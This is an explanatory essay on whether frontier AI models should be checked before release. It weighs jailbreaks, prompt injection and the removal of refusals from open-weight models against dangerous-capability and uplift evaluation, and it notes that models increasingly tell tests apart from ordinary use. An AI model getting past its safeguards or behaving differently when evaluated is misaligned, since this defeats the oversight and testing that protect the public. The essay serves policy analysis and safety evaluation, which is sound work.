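# Jailbreaks, Dangerous Capability and the Case for Checking AI Models Before Release

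## The 2023 argument for checking AI models before release

A frontier AI model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. The best-known examples are the language models behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. A company trains one very large model on text and computer code, and people then use it for translation, programming, medical questions and many other tasks. The developer cannot predict every request, and some users want help with fraud, hacking or weapons. Developers try to stop them with safeguards, meaning any measures against misuse of a released model. Since 2023, researchers, companies and legislators have argued over whether safeguards are enough or whether governments should also require a check on each new frontier model before its release.

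A pre-deployment gate requires a model to pass an assessment before it is deployed, much as a new drug must pass trials before a company may sell it. Deployment means making a model available, whether through a chatbot, an interface that other companies build on, or a public download. Without a gate, the developer alone decides when a model is ready.

### Refusals and jailbreaks

The best-known safeguard is the refusal, in which a model declines a request its developer considers harmful. Models learn to refuse through training rather than from fixed rules in the software, and *GPT-4 Technical Report* (OpenAI, 2023) describes how. OpenAI first tuned GPT-4 on human feedback, which steers a model towards the kind of answer people prefer. After this, the model sometimes gave advice on committing crimes and sometimes refused innocent questions. OpenAI then used GPT-4 itself to grade answers against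 a written rubric, sorting each into a class such as a proper refusal, an evasive refusal, disallowed content or a safe reply. Training rewarded the model for refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones. The later version, for example, answered a question about where to find cheap cigarettes that an early version had refused.

OpenAI reported that GPT-4 responded to disallowed requests 82% less often than GPT-3.5. In *Testimony before the U.S. Senate*, Altman (2023), the company's chief executive, put the refusal rate above 99%. But OpenAI acknowledged that jailbreaks still worked on the model at release. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to do what its refusals or other safeguards should prevent, and a universal jailbreak works across a wide range of forbidden requests. A high average refusal rate offers little protection against a determined person, who needs only one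 input that works and can then reuse it or pass it on.

Developers have since added other layers, including separate programs that monitor conversations for harmful content and systems that detect and ban malicious users. These have made jailbreaks harder but not impossible. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from December 2025, records a universal jailbreak for every system the institute had tested. But between two models released six months apart, the time experts needed to get past the biological safeguards rose from 10 minutes to more than 7 hours. In July 2026, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, by the research organisation FAR.AI (2026), reported attacks on four leading models, with costs that varied more than a hundredfold. For two of the models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, it reported no universal jailbreak below an estimated $14,000. The systems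 available in 2023, when people argued for checking models before release, were much easier to jailbreak.

### The case made in July 2023

That spring, people were already calling for AI models to have to pass checks before release. Altman asked Congress to consider licensing or registration for models above a capability threshold, with internal and external testing before release. *Certified Safe* (2024), a study of approval regulation, lists others who wanted something similar, including Jason Matheny, head of the think tank RAND, and Senators Blumenthal and Hawley, whose framework would have made licences conditional on pre-deployment testing.

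Markus Anderljung of the Centre for the Governance of AI and 23 co-authors set out the argument in detail in *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023), published on 6 July 2023. Some worked at universities and think tanks, others at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, and being listed as an author did not imply agreement with every claim. In a shorter summary under the same title, three of them, Anderljung, Schuett and Trager, called it healthy to suspect a paper with industry authors of industry bias. That suspicion applies particularly to licensing, which the full paper warns could concentrate power in the companies that hold the licences.

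Anderljung and colleagues define frontier models as highly capable foundation models (models trained on broad data and adaptable to many tasks) that could have capabilities dangerous enough to pose severe risks to public safety. Their examples are letting a non-expert make new biological or chemical weapons, mounting catastrophic cyberattacks, producing tailored disinformation with hardly any human effort, and evading human control. They exclude narrow tools built for one hazardous purpose, because their makers can foresee the harm and more targeted laws can deal with them. They argue, for three reasons, that rules for particular sectors, such as policing or power grids, would not be enough for general models.

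**Unexpected capabilities.** Developers can forecast fairly well how a larger model will do on its training objective, which for a language model usually means predicting the next word. They are much worse at forecasting particular skills. Modular arithmetic, unscrambling words and answering questions in Farsi all seemed to arrive abruptly as models grew. Some researchers think these jumps result from how the skills are measured, because a test that credits only exact answers makes improvement look sudden when a test with partial credit would show it to be gradual. Anderljung and colleagues reply that exact answers are often what counts, and that nobody knows beforehand which smoother measure would have predicted them. This reply seems good enough for a regulator, since the argument depends on developers failing to foresee a capability, not on how suddenly it appears.

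Capabilities also grow after release. Customers tune a model on their own data, connect it to search engines and other software, or discover that it solves harder problems when they ask it to reason step by step. Nobody can identify a model's dangers from its design alone, so someone has to test the finished model. This supports checking models before release, but it also limits what those checks can achieve. The 2023 paper acknowledges that exhaustive testing is nearly impossible and that release to real users had been a main way of finding out what models could do. It therefore recommends that developers repeat a lighter risk assessment after release, perhaps every three months, and keep the ability to withdraw a model quickly.

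**Deployment safety.** Anderljung and colleagues discuss jailbreaks as part of the general difficulty of specifying what a model should do and making sure that it does it. They grant that training a model to reject harmful instructions can be effective, but note that users have still found ways around such training "in some cases", through jailbreaking and through prompt injection, in which text from an outsider overrides the developer's restrictions. They find it unclear whether developers will be able to prevent the misuse of dangerous capabilities reliably, and call this an open technical problem.

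The paper's sources for jailbreaking included a website that collected jailbreaks and a news story about jailbreaking as a pastime. These were good evidence that users could get around refusals, but not that they could get anything dangerous by doing so, and the authors did not present them as such. They argued that if a model has a dangerous capability, its developer cannot count on refusals to keep that capability out of the wrong hands. Jailbreaks show only that refusals are unreliable. The paper's reason for thinking a model might have a dangerous capability is that capabilities are unpredictable.

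The passage ends with a different problem, which would remain even if jailbreaks stopped. The same ability can serve good and bad ends. A company uses a model's copywriting for internal communications, and a propagandist uses it for disinformation. One person alters a photograph with the subject's consent, and another does it to harass. The developer, while building the model, cannot see the context that distinguishes these uses. Refusals strict enough to stop the propagandist will also obstruct the company, while lenient ones will let through malicious users who ask politely. Checking models before release does not avoid this trade-off, because holding a model back from terrorists also holds it back from vaccine researchers.

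Because safeguards are not dependable, an assessor has to ask what a model could do for someone who gets past them. A companion paper published two months earlier, *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023), had made this a working rule. It separated tests of what a model can do from tests of how it tends to behave, and put resistance to malicious users in the second group. It proposed treating a model as highly dangerous if its capabilities would be enough to cause extreme harm when misused by someone or applied harmfully by the model itself. Releasing such a model would then require very strong controls.

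**Proliferation.** In 2023, training a leading model cost tens of millions of dollars, while running one cost very little by comparison, so far more people could misuse such a model than could build it. In February of that year, Meta gave researchers access to the weights of its LLaMA model (the learned numbers that make up a model), and within a week users had posted them publicly in breach of the terms of access. Anderljung and colleagues estimate that DeepMind had built a rival to OpenAI's GPT-3 about seven months after GPT-3 was announced. Thieves can also steal a model, even before its release.

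This is why the timing of the check matters. A developer that runs a model on its own computers can patch its safeguards or switch it off. It can't do either with an open-weight model, whose weights anyone can download, and the UK AI Security Institute notes that users can cheaply strip trained refusals from such models. Citing outside data, the institute put open models only four to eight months behind closed ones. An assessment after an open-weight release therefore comes too late to change anything, which is probably the paper's most straightforward argument for requiring a check before release.

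### From assessment to licence

Anderljung and colleagues propose assessing which dangerous capabilities a model has or could have, and how reliably its developer can control it. They say outside experts should scrutinise both parts of the assessment. The result would then determine which of four grades of release terms applies to the model.

| Result of the assessment | Terms of release | Example given |
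|---|---|---|
| No severe risk, even allowing for later enhancements | No extra restrictions | A chatbot that answers school-level biology questions |
| No severe risk found, but considerable uncertainty | Limits on who receives the weights; close monitoring, for example for 12 months | An assistant that digests scientific literature as well as a person but has no new insights |
| Severe risk in some uses, safe in others | Release with strong safeguards, such as identity checks on customers | An assistant that helps develop vaccines but, without safeguards, could also help defeat them |
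| Severe risk that safeguards cannot confidently contain | No release; protection against theft, possibly deletion | An assistant that could create a pandemic pathogen largely by itself |

How much a jailbreak matters depends on the row. It is an embarrassment for the school-level chatbot but much more serious for the vaccine assistant, which belongs in the bottom row if its safeguards fail.

The mildest way to enforce such standards is for governments to encourage voluntary self-regulation, with certificates for companies that comply, but the 2023 paper argues that this is unlikely to be enough. Governments could also make the standards compulsory and give a supervisory authority power to publicise violations, impose fines or bar an offender from the market. These penalties apply after a company has broken the rules, whereas a licence requires compliance beforehand. A deployment licence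 would let a developer release a frontier model widely only after showing that it meets the standards. A development licence would apply earlier, before the model is built, to cover models that thieves might steal or that a company might use internally without releasing them. The United States already has comparable requirements for experimental aircraft and for laboratories that hold dangerous pathogens.

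Anderljung and colleagues would reserve licensing for the highest-risk activities, where evidence points to potential large-scale harm and other approaches look inadequate. They thought that requiring licenses for the systems of 2023 could burden developers out of proportion to the risk. In their summary, they left open whether licensing was warranted or even feasible yet.

### Models that "could" be dangerous

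Anderljung and colleagues concede that the foundation models then in use "do not yet appear to possess dangerous capabilities" of the severity they had defined, and they repeat the point in an appendix. GPT-4 had been on the market for nearly four months. By their account, none of the jailbreaks they cited appeared to have made possible the kind of harm their proposal was meant to prevent.

"Frontier AI Regulation" defines frontier models to include those that could have dangerous capabilities as well as those that do. The definition is this broad because many of the paper's recommendations, such as forecasting a model's abilities before training and testing it before release, apply before anyone knows whether the model is dangerous. If the rules covered only models already known to be dangerous, developers would not have to check new ones. The paper therefore advises regulators to assume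 that the next generation of models might meet the definition. As a first rough marker, it suggests any model trained with more than 10^26 computational operations, which at the time cost around $100 million or more.

The rule will also catch harmless models, and Anderljung and colleagues admit that any such definition will probably be too broad. They give no figure for the probability that next-generation models would have these capabilities, calling it "ambiguous" but high enough to justify targeted regulation. The full paper also sets a demanding test, counting a capability as dangerous only if access to it significantly raises the risk of harm compared with what people could do without the model.

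The concession describes 2023, and the situation has since changed. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) report in *International AI Safety Report 2026* that several companies released models in 2025 with additional safeguards because their tests could not rule out meaningful help to novices in developing biological weapons. Those results leave the danger possible but do not demonstrate it. Bengio and colleagues also report that testing before release has become harder because models more often distinguish a test from ordinary use.

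The 2023 argument is disputed because, as far as anyone could tell, the models people were then jailbreaking had no severely dangerous capabilities, and the decision to regulate their successors was based on the possibility that those models might have such capabilities. Critics say that getting past a model's refusal matters only if the model is dangerous.

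## The objection: bypassing refusals matters only if the model is dangerous

Suppose someone tricks a chatbot into explaining something its developer trained it to refuse, and the same explanation appears on the first page of a web search. The jailbreak has worked, but the user is no more dangerous than before. According to the objection, the jailbreaks of 2023 and 2024 were all more or less like this. The argument runs:

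1. A bypassed refusal is not itself a harm.
2. A bypass leads to severe harm only if the model gives the user a dangerous ability that the user lacked.
3. The models of 2023 and 2024 gave users no such ability beyond what web search already offered.
4. So the jailbreaks of those models gave no reason to require a check before release.

The claims about what a bypass is and when it leads to severe harm are conceptual. A refusal exists to withhold help, and withholding help makes no difference to someone who can get it elsewhere. The claim about the models of 2023 and 2024 is empirical, so it could be true of one model and false of the next, and only tests or experience could show which.

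Supporters of regulation largely accept the conceptual part of this objection, which Anderljung and colleagues had built into their definition of a dangerous capability. Later attempts to grade jailbreaks use the same idea. Under Anthropic's 2026 draft scale, a jailbreak that takes an attacker no further than existing tools gets the lowest level and is not scored further. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, recommends that the US government also weigh how dangerous the unlocked material is and whether people could already get it.

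*A call for a quantitative report card for AI bioterrorism* recommends treating capability as a matter of how difficult a task is, rather than as something a person either has or lacks. The essay grants the sceptics' point that a terrorist could eventually do with Google Scholar anything he does with a language model. A cult in Oregon carried out a biological attack decades before such models existed. But a model that saves a year of reading still makes a difference, because some people would have given up during that year. The objection is therefore better put as a question about how much the model improves the user's chances.

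### The risk as a product

A simple formula shows how jailbreaks and capability combine:

*added harm = attempts × chance the safeguards fail × added chance of success × size of the harm*

Attempts are the times in a year when someone seriously tries to cause the harm and asks the model for help. The added chance of success is the chance with the model's full help minus the chance without it.

The following numbers are invented. Each year 100 people attempt an attack, and every successful attack does $10 million of damage. Without AI, 1% of attempts succeed, so the expected damage is $10 million a year. Model A would leave the success rate at 1%, Model B would raise it to 3%, and Model C to 21%. Weak safeguards fail 90% of the time and strong ones 10%.

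| Invented model | Added chance of success | Added damage a year, weak safeguards | Added damage a year, strong safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | $0 | $0 |
| B | 2 percentage points | $18 million | $2 million |
| C | 20 percentage points | $180 million | $20 million |

Weak safeguards multiply every model's added damage by nine, but Model A's added damage is zero either way. The objection is therefore right about Model A, because jailbreaking it adds no damage. But Model C with strong safeguards adds more damage than Model B with weak ones. A developer can improve its safeguards with every release and still produce a riskier model if capability grows faster.

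Researchers have published more careful versions of this calculation. Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, start with the yearly risk in a given situation:

*R = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt*

Here *a* is the expected number of attempts, *D* is the expected damage from a success, *f(t)* describes how much time people are willing to invest, and *p(t)* is the chance of success after investing time *t*. The model's uplift is *R* with the safeguarded model available minus *R* with no model.

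In this version, safeguards delay the attacker. A user who needs *r* answers and could get *Q* of them a week from an unprotected model would finish in *r/Q* weeks. Evading the safeguards takes a further *E(r)* weeks, so the user reaches the same chance of success only after *r/Q + E(r)* weeks. Safeguards reduce risk to the extent that people give up before then. Safeguards that a user can bypass within a day with a universal jailbreak would therefore do little to slow an attempt lasting months.

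Clymer and colleagues also simulated what would happen if safeguards suddenly stopped working altogether. With their example settings, three months passed before the risk crossed the developer's limit, which would leave time to restrict access. They acknowledge that the method suits slow attempts to cause harm, and that dealing with harm caused within days remains an open problem.

In *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, Righetti (2025) used a six-parameter model to estimate the chance that a lone attacker causes an epidemic, which he put at 0.15% a year without advanced AI help. He then considered a future AI system that could help plan an attack and would let an extra 10% of science and engineering graduates make a virus as complex as influenza. Without further precautions, the yearly chance rose to about 1%, adding about 12,000 expected deaths a year. The 1% figure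 is very uncertain, with a 90% range of 0.15% to 13%, and he did not conclude that any existing model had these capabilities. Calculations like this are probably more useful for finding where experts disagree than for settling the matter.

### Safeguards and hazard are separate questions

The formula multiplies the weakness of a model's safeguards by the hazard they guard against, so a model can score badly on one factor and well on the other.

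| | Low hazard | High hazard |
|---|---|---|
| **Weak safeguards** | Jailbreaks are common and embarrassing but add little severe harm | Anyone who finds a jailbreak gets serious help |
| **Strong safeguards** | Little to protect; refusals mostly inconvenience honest users | Safety depends on the safeguards continuing to hold |

The objection places the chatbots of 2023 in the top left cell, as models that can be jailbroken but aren't dangerous. A successful jailbreak is evidence that a model belongs in the top row, but it doesn't establish whether the model is dangerous, which determines the column.

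A model's capability is also a poor predictor of which row it belongs in. In *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025), a talk by a researcher at the UK AI Security Institute, scores on capability benchmarks accounted for only about 10% of the variation in models' resistance to jailbreaks. Davies attributes the improvement in safeguards to engineering effort, not to more intelligent models. Developers also put more of that effort into some dangers than others. Getting past safeguards took about five hours for biological misuse and ten minutes for other harmful content, so a single model can belong in different rows for different dangers. Leading developers' models also differ from one another. In July 2026, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* reported attack costs that varied a hundredfold across models, with Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro at the low end.

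Finding out whether a model is dangerous requires testing it with its refusals removed or greatly reduced. A model that gives no dangerous help with its refusals in place may be harmless, or it may be able to give that help but refuse to. *Mind the Mitigation Gap*, published by FAR.AI, argues that developers have often reported only half of what an outsider would need. Google tested Gemini 1.5 only with its safeguards on. Anthropic tested versions of Claude 3 and 3.5 that seldom refused, but did not report results with safeguards. Meta offered little more than a sentence saying that it had not detected "meaningful uplift" from Llama 3.1 405B. For an open-weight model like Llama, the result without refusals matters most because users can remove the refusals themselves.

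### Where the product breaks down

The formula assumes that a model changes only the chance that an attempt succeeds. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) drops that assumption. For nine kinds of cyberattack, it estimates how AI affects the number of attackers, how often each one attacks, how likely an attack is to succeed and how much damage it does. In seven of the nine, the AI systems of the time raised the estimated risk, and no single factor accounted for most of the increase. Human experts supplied the estimates for only one kind of attack, with language models simulating experts for the rest. The paper advises against basing decisions on the exact figures.

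Even so, their approach exposes a gap in the objection. Suppose Model A still leaves the chance of success at 1%, but saves enough labour that attackers make 200 attempts a year instead of 100. Expected damage doubles to $20 million, but the simple formula puts the increase at zero. An accurate estimate subtracts the total damage expected without the model from the total expected with it. Defenders of the objection can accept this by counting easier and more frequent attacks as an ability the user lacked. But then they can't prove a model harmless by showing that its answers are no better than a search engine's.

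The factors are also not independent. Righetti assumes that science graduates with good AI coaching would be twice as likely to try in a given year. Weak safeguards could have a similar effect by attracting people who would not otherwise have tried.

Jailbreaking a model can also make its answers worse. *The Jailbreak Tax* (2025) tested jailbreaks on models trained to refuse mathematics questions, which are easy to mark. The jailbreaks worked, but accuracy fell by as much as 92%. This supports the objection, since a model that has stopped refusing may still give bad answers. However, the effect seems to fade as models improve. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026) measured 28 jailbreaks on Anthropic's models. The small Claude Haiku 4.5 lost an average of 33.1% of its benchmark performance, while the much more capable Claude Opus 4.6, at its highest reasoning setting,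 lost 7.7%. Poor answers from jailbroken models in 2023 are therefore a weak guide to how useful a later jailbroken model would be.

Some outputs do harm even if the user could have found the same material elsewhere. Sexual images of children are the clearest case, because producing one is wrong whether or not it gives the user any new ability. Bypassing a refusal here is very close to a harm in itself. An essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University discusses people who suffered mental or physical harm after using chatbots, and notes that long conversations can wear down a model's safety training. In such cases the person harmed is the user, who was not trying to gain a dangerous ability. All these cases justify refusals and perhaps testing, but they add little support to the 2023 argument, which concerned severe risks to public safety.

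### Is safety a property of the model?

A more radical criticism is that looking for danger inside the model is usually a mistake. In *AI safety is not a model property*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) compare building a model that nobody can misuse to building a computer that nobody can use for bad things. Whether an output is dangerous depends largely on what someone does with it, and an attacker can hide the intended use from the model.

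Their main example is phishing, in which a criminal sends an email that lures the recipient to a malicious page or attachment. The email itself may be an ordinary message about a work deadline. The harmful content is in the page or attachment, which the model never sees, so a model could reliably refuse to write phishing emails only by refusing to write emails at all. Similarly, someone spreading disinformation can ask a model for accurate summaries of real news stories and add the misleading context afterwards. Narayanan and Kapoor cite research in which true but misleading content on social media did 50 times as much as false content to increase vaccine hesitancy.

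The objection is that jailbreaking a harmless model doesn't matter. Narayanan and Kapoor go further and argue that much misuse needs no jailbreak. They think jailbreaks may be fixable, but better refusals would not stop a request that looks innocent. In the formula, the chance that safeguards fail on such a request is close to one, even if nobody finds a jailbreak. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that most defences belong outside the model, for example in the email scanners and lists of malicious web addresses that already catch phishing messages written by people.

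They apply the same reasoning to biological weapons. They say that information about pathogens is on the internet, and that the difficult steps are obtaining materials, working with live cultures and spreading the result. Most of a would-be attacker's questions would be about general biology, so a model would have to refuse all bioengineering questions to be sure of not helping.

This example is less convincing than the phishing one, because "to be sure" requires certainty. Refusing a small number of especially sensitive requests could lower an attacker's chances, or delay him by months, without eliminating the risk. The alternatives to refusal are also worse, because a spam filter can stop a phishing email after someone has written it, but stopping a pathogen after its release is far harder and more expensive.

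Two months later Cullen O'Keefe (2024), in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*, replied that some safety measures belong in the model and others in the wider system or its use. Choosing between them takes skill, and he thinks blanket statements that rule out either are unhelpful. That seems right, although the two sides are closer than their titles suggest. Narayanan and Kapoor allow "a few exceptions", including child abuse images and copyrighted text that a model has memorised. They also listed non-consensual intimate images at first, but withdrew the example after a reader pointed out that a model can't determine whether the subject consented. They still think it worthwhile for a model to refuse all nude images, because honest users lose much less than they would if it refused to write emails.

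So in practice, whether a model should refuse depends on how many innocent requests the refusal would block and whether anyone could stop the harm later. Other researchers have tried to ease that trade-off. *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (2025) accepts that the same request can be harmless from one person and harmful from another, and proposes verifying users' identity or institution to supply the missing context. *Position: Capability Control Should be a Separate Goal From Alignment* (2026) recommends combining limits on training data, changes to the model itself and controls on the finished system, because they fail in different ways.

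Narayanan and Kapoor don't reject testing either. They would use red teaming, in which testers act as attackers, as an early warning of what real attackers will soon be able to do. They want independent parties to lead it because developers have an incentive not to find out what their models can do. A developer that builds a powerful attack tool from its own model will have to admit that it is knowingly releasing something useful to attackers. This proposal is close to the outside scrutiny that Anderljung and colleagues had asked for. The remaining disagreement is about what to do with a bad result. Anderljung and colleagues would restrict or refuse the release, while Narayanan and Kapoor would mainly strengthen defences elsewhere.

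### What a claim about biological risk has to show

The most thorough defence of the empirical premise is *The Reality of AI and Biorisk*, which Peppin, Reuel and colleagues published in December 2024. Several of its authors worked at the AI companies Cohere and Mistral, which had an interest in lighter regulation, much as some of the 2023 authors had an interest in licensing. Others came from universities and the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body.

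Peppin and colleagues say that a credible claim that AI raises the risk of a biological attack needs a sound threat model, meaning a specific account of how AI would make an attack more likely, and a robust test of that account. The threat model has to specify the kind of AI system, because a language model that helps someone gather information poses a different threat from a specialised tool that helps a trained scientist design proteins. The test needs a baseline so that it measures what the model adds to sources such as the internet. The analysis also has to cover every step from forming a harmful intention to making, testing and spreading a biological agent. They cite an estimate that only about 30,000 people in the world have the necessary skills and access to materials.

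Peppin and colleagues found that the published work fell short of this. Studies comparing language models with the internet had not shown that the models significantly increased people's ability to plan an attack, and Peppin and colleagues knew of no study linking better information to success in the later steps. They concluded that the models then available posed no immediate risk.

The point about the whole chain is important, but it supports the objection less than it may appear to. In a hypothetical attack with three steps, the chance of completing the planning might be 20%, the laboratory work 1% and the release 10%, making the overall chance 0.02%. If a model doubles the chance of completing the planning, the overall chance doubles to 0.04%. The later steps keep the total low, but they cancel the model's contribution only if one of them is impossible. For a harm as large as a pandemic,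 doubling a very small chance could still be serious.

The conclusion also rests on research that Peppin and colleagues describe as nascent, often speculative and limited in its methods. If the methods are too immature to show that models are dangerous, they can't show that models are safe either. The review gives good grounds for rejecting confident claims that chatbots had already put biological weapons within everyone's reach, but weaker grounds for claiming that they added nothing. Peppin and colleagues say that their findings don't settle anything about later models and that it would be "irresponsible" to dismiss the possibility of AI increasing biological risk.

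### Present danger and future danger

The objection is correct that being able to jailbreak a model does not by itself make the model dangerous now. The model must also have dangerous capabilities, and Anderljung and colleagues conceded that the models of 2023 did not yet appear to have them.

But their case for regulation was about later models, and the objection's conclusion doesn't follow for those. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the current model is Model A and the next has a 5% chance of being Model C. Jailbreaks of the current model add no damage. But if the next model's safeguards are just as weak, its expected added damage is 5% of $180 million, or $9 million a year. With strong safeguards it would be $1 million. Jailbreaks of a harmless model are therefore useful evidence of how well the same kinds of safeguards would work on a dangerous one.

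Critics can reasonably answer that the 5% is made up. If the probability is low enough, the burden of a licensing system would outweigh its benefits. Critics can fairly ask for the kind of threat model that Peppin and colleagues describe before accepting that the probability is high. But developers did begin to report that their models were getting closer to dangerous capability. Clymer and colleagues quote OpenAI as saying in early 2025 that its models were "on the cusp" of crossing its threshold for high risk. This was a company's forecast from its own tests, but it meant that critics could no longer simply extend their premise about the models of 2023 and 2024 to later ones.

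If jailbreaks matter only once a model is dangerous, someone has to find out when a model becomes dangerous, and jailbreaks alone won't show this. People who accept the objection can therefore still want each new model tested without its refusals before release, though not necessarily a law requiring such tests.

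## Uplift and the baseline it is measured against

To find out whether a model is dangerous, testers compare two conditions. In one, a person attempts a task with the model. In the other, the same sort of person attempts the same task without it, using whatever tools would have been to hand anyway. Uplift is the difference between the two results:

*uplift = chance of success with the baseline tools and the model − chance of success with the baseline tools alone*

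The person has the baseline tools both with and without the model, so choosing different tools can change the measured uplift as much as changing the model. An uplift figure therefore means little without a description of the person, the task and the baseline.

### Answers and test scores are not uplift

A frightening answer from a chatbot is not evidence of uplift. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, give the example of language models that produce accurate information about pandemic pathogens. The same information is on the internet, so two researchers can disagree completely about the risk from the same output. Even information that is not available elsewhere may be of no practical use. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2023) did not require the company's stricter safeguards for a model that supplies weapons-related information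 no search engine would turn up, but too unreliably to help anyone in practice.

Benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks, measure the model working alone. A model may do very well on one but give a novice little uplift, because the novice does not know what to ask or cannot tell a good answer from a bad one. A model that fails a hard task by itself can also save an expert weeks of work on parts of it. *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don’t Capture Real-World Risk* (2025) criticizes tests of hacking skill on similar grounds, and recommends combining these tests with analysis of how attackers operate and what damage they would do.

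Anthropic's 2023 policy counts lower costs and new methods of attack as uplift, as well as greater success. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) treats an outcome as new if nobody could previously have achieved it at that scale, at that cost or with that little skill.

### One dataset, several sizes of effect

Suppose 2,000 people with basic scientific training each write a plan for a difficult but harmless laboratory task. All of them have web search, and half also have a model. Experts mark the plans out of 100 and judge that only a plan scoring 80 or more would work. The numbers are invented.

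| Score | People with search only | People with search and the model |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 520 | 480 |
| 50 | 470 | 480 |
| 90 | 10 | 40 |
| **Average score** | **40** | **42** |

The average rises by only 2 points out of 100, or 5% in relative terms, but the share of people with a workable plan rises from 1% to 4%, which is a gain of 3 percentage points, or a fourfold increase. A developer could accurately report the 2-point rise, and a critic could accurately report the fourfold increase.

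A large average gain can be just as misleading. If the model had instead raised every score of 30 in the search-only group to 60, the average would have risen from 40 to 55.6, but no more of the plans would have been workable.

For severe harms, the share of people who cross the danger threshold is probably the most relevant of these measures, because a plan that half works does not cause half the harm. But this share depends on where the experts set the threshold. If they had set it at 50, the share would have risen from 48% to 52% instead of increasing fourfold.

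*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) recommends stating increases in risk in absolute terms rather than as ratios, because a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks. The risk formula also uses the absolute gain, multiplying it by the number of attempts.

But most trials test only one step of a longer chain. For these trials the ratio is more useful, because doubling the chance of completing one step doubles the chance of completing the whole attack, as in the earlier three-step example. A study should report both measures, along with the success rate in the group without the model.

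### Six steps for assessing marginal risk

Kapoor, Bommasani and their co-authors wrote their paper during an argument about whether companies should release open-weight models. The 25 authors came from 16 organisations. Most were academics, but some worked at companies such as Meta and Hugging Face that publish or host open models. They defined marginal risk as the extra risk of deliberate misuse that open models create compared with closed models or with older technology such as web search. A complete analysis, they argued, has six steps:

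1. Identify the threat, including who would carry it out, how, and with what resources. A lone hacker and a government need separate analyses.
2. Establish how much risk already exists without open models.
3. Describe the defences that already exist, whether technical, like spam filters, or legal, like laws against distributing images of child abuse.
4. Look for evidence that the models add risk which those defences would not contain.
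5. Consider how easily people could build new defences, perhaps using the same models.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

Kapoor and colleagues then examined two cases and reached opposite conclusions. One was the making of sexual images of people without their consent. People had long used Photoshop and face-swapping software to do this, and one automated service on the messaging app Telegram had produced more than 100,000 such images of women. Open models still made the problem worse, because users could adapt them to depict a particular person, people without technical skill could then use the adapted version, and some models would run on a phone. There were already documented victims, and good defences were hard to find. The researchers judged the marginal risk considerable.

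It judged the marginal risk low for software that searches automatically for security flaws. Attackers already had such tools, the authors knew of no evidence that criminals had succeeded with open models, and defenders could use the models too. However, this conclusion assumed that defenders would keep better access to the best tools and that improving models would not greatly change the balance between attack and defence. It also covered only finding flaws, so writing malicious software would need a separate analysis.

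Kapoor and colleagues also applied the six steps to seven published studies of different kinds of misuse and found six of them incomplete. The studies of bioweapons and cyberattacks neither established the existing risk nor gave evidence of marginal risk. Kapoor and colleagues concluded that research at the time was insufficient to characterise the marginal risk in these areas.

The paper did not find that the risk is low. It states that an incomplete analysis is not necessarily flawed, but does not by itself demonstrate an increase in risk. Citing the paper as proof that chatbots added nothing to biological risk is the same mistake as citing one of the incomplete studies as proof that they did.

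Some later work has tried to fill the gap at the second step. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) first estimates how often a type of attack would succeed without language models, using historical frequencies, incident reports and expert review, and then accounts for the models' effect.

The framework's authors acknowledge that it has limits. It can't weigh a release's benefits against its risks or account for dangers nobody has thought of. It also lets the analyst pick the baseline, and jailbreaks complicate that choice. Open release looks much riskier than closed release if the closed model's safeguards work, but the marginal risk of publishing the weights shrinks if users can easily jailbreak the closed model.

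### Which baseline?

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a new model gives a novice with web search a 10% chance of completing some dangerous task. Its uplift could be any of the following.

| Baseline | Chance without the new model | Chance with it | Uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web search alone | 2% | 10% | 8 points |
| Search plus models from 2023 | 3% | 10% | 7 points |
| Search plus the best current open-weight model | 8% | 10% | 2 points |
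| Search plus help from a human expert | 15% | 16% | 1 point |

Web search alone was the usual baseline at first. OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* compared GPT-4 with the internet, and the company's 2025 framework similarly measures help to novices against the tools available in 2021. Anthropic's 2023 policy used search engines and textbooks, and deliberately left out other companies' language models to avoid a "race to the bottom". Anthropic held that a rival's dangerous model would not make Anthropic's own acceptable.

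A fixed baseline like this lets people compare models released years apart. But the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, points out that the world changes for reasons unrelated to any one developer, and that a company that keeps to an old standard may fall behind less careful rivals.

**Search plus earlier models** can also be a fixed baseline if the analyst picks a date and keeps to it. For the most advanced biological and chemical threats, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) suggests imagining a world with only the best AI models of 2023. If the analyst instead compares each model with its immediate predecessor, the baseline moves with every release, so the comparison works well for detecting a sudden jump in uplift but is likely to miss a steady rise.

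Some developers support using **search plus open-weight models** as the baseline. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) reports that Microsoft's framework counts currently available open-weight models among the existing tools. The argument for including them is that nobody can recall them, so an attacker will have them whether or not the next model is released. This argument is weaker for closed models, which their developers can withdraw.

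But *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) warns against letting a developer justify each open-weight release by comparing it with the last one. It accepts that comparisons with other models can be informative, but calls relying on them this way a "slippery slope", because every release permanently raises the baseline for the next.

The right baseline depends partly on whether attackers already have expert help. A state laboratory with experienced virologists may gain almost nothing from a model that would greatly improve a novice's chances. Experts can also be the standard a model has to reach. Anthropic's 2026 policy sets one of its thresholds at the point where a well-funded team could use a model instead of recruiting one of a few hundred world-leading specialists. A test of this threshold measures whether the model can replace such an expert,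 so the comparison group should not have one.

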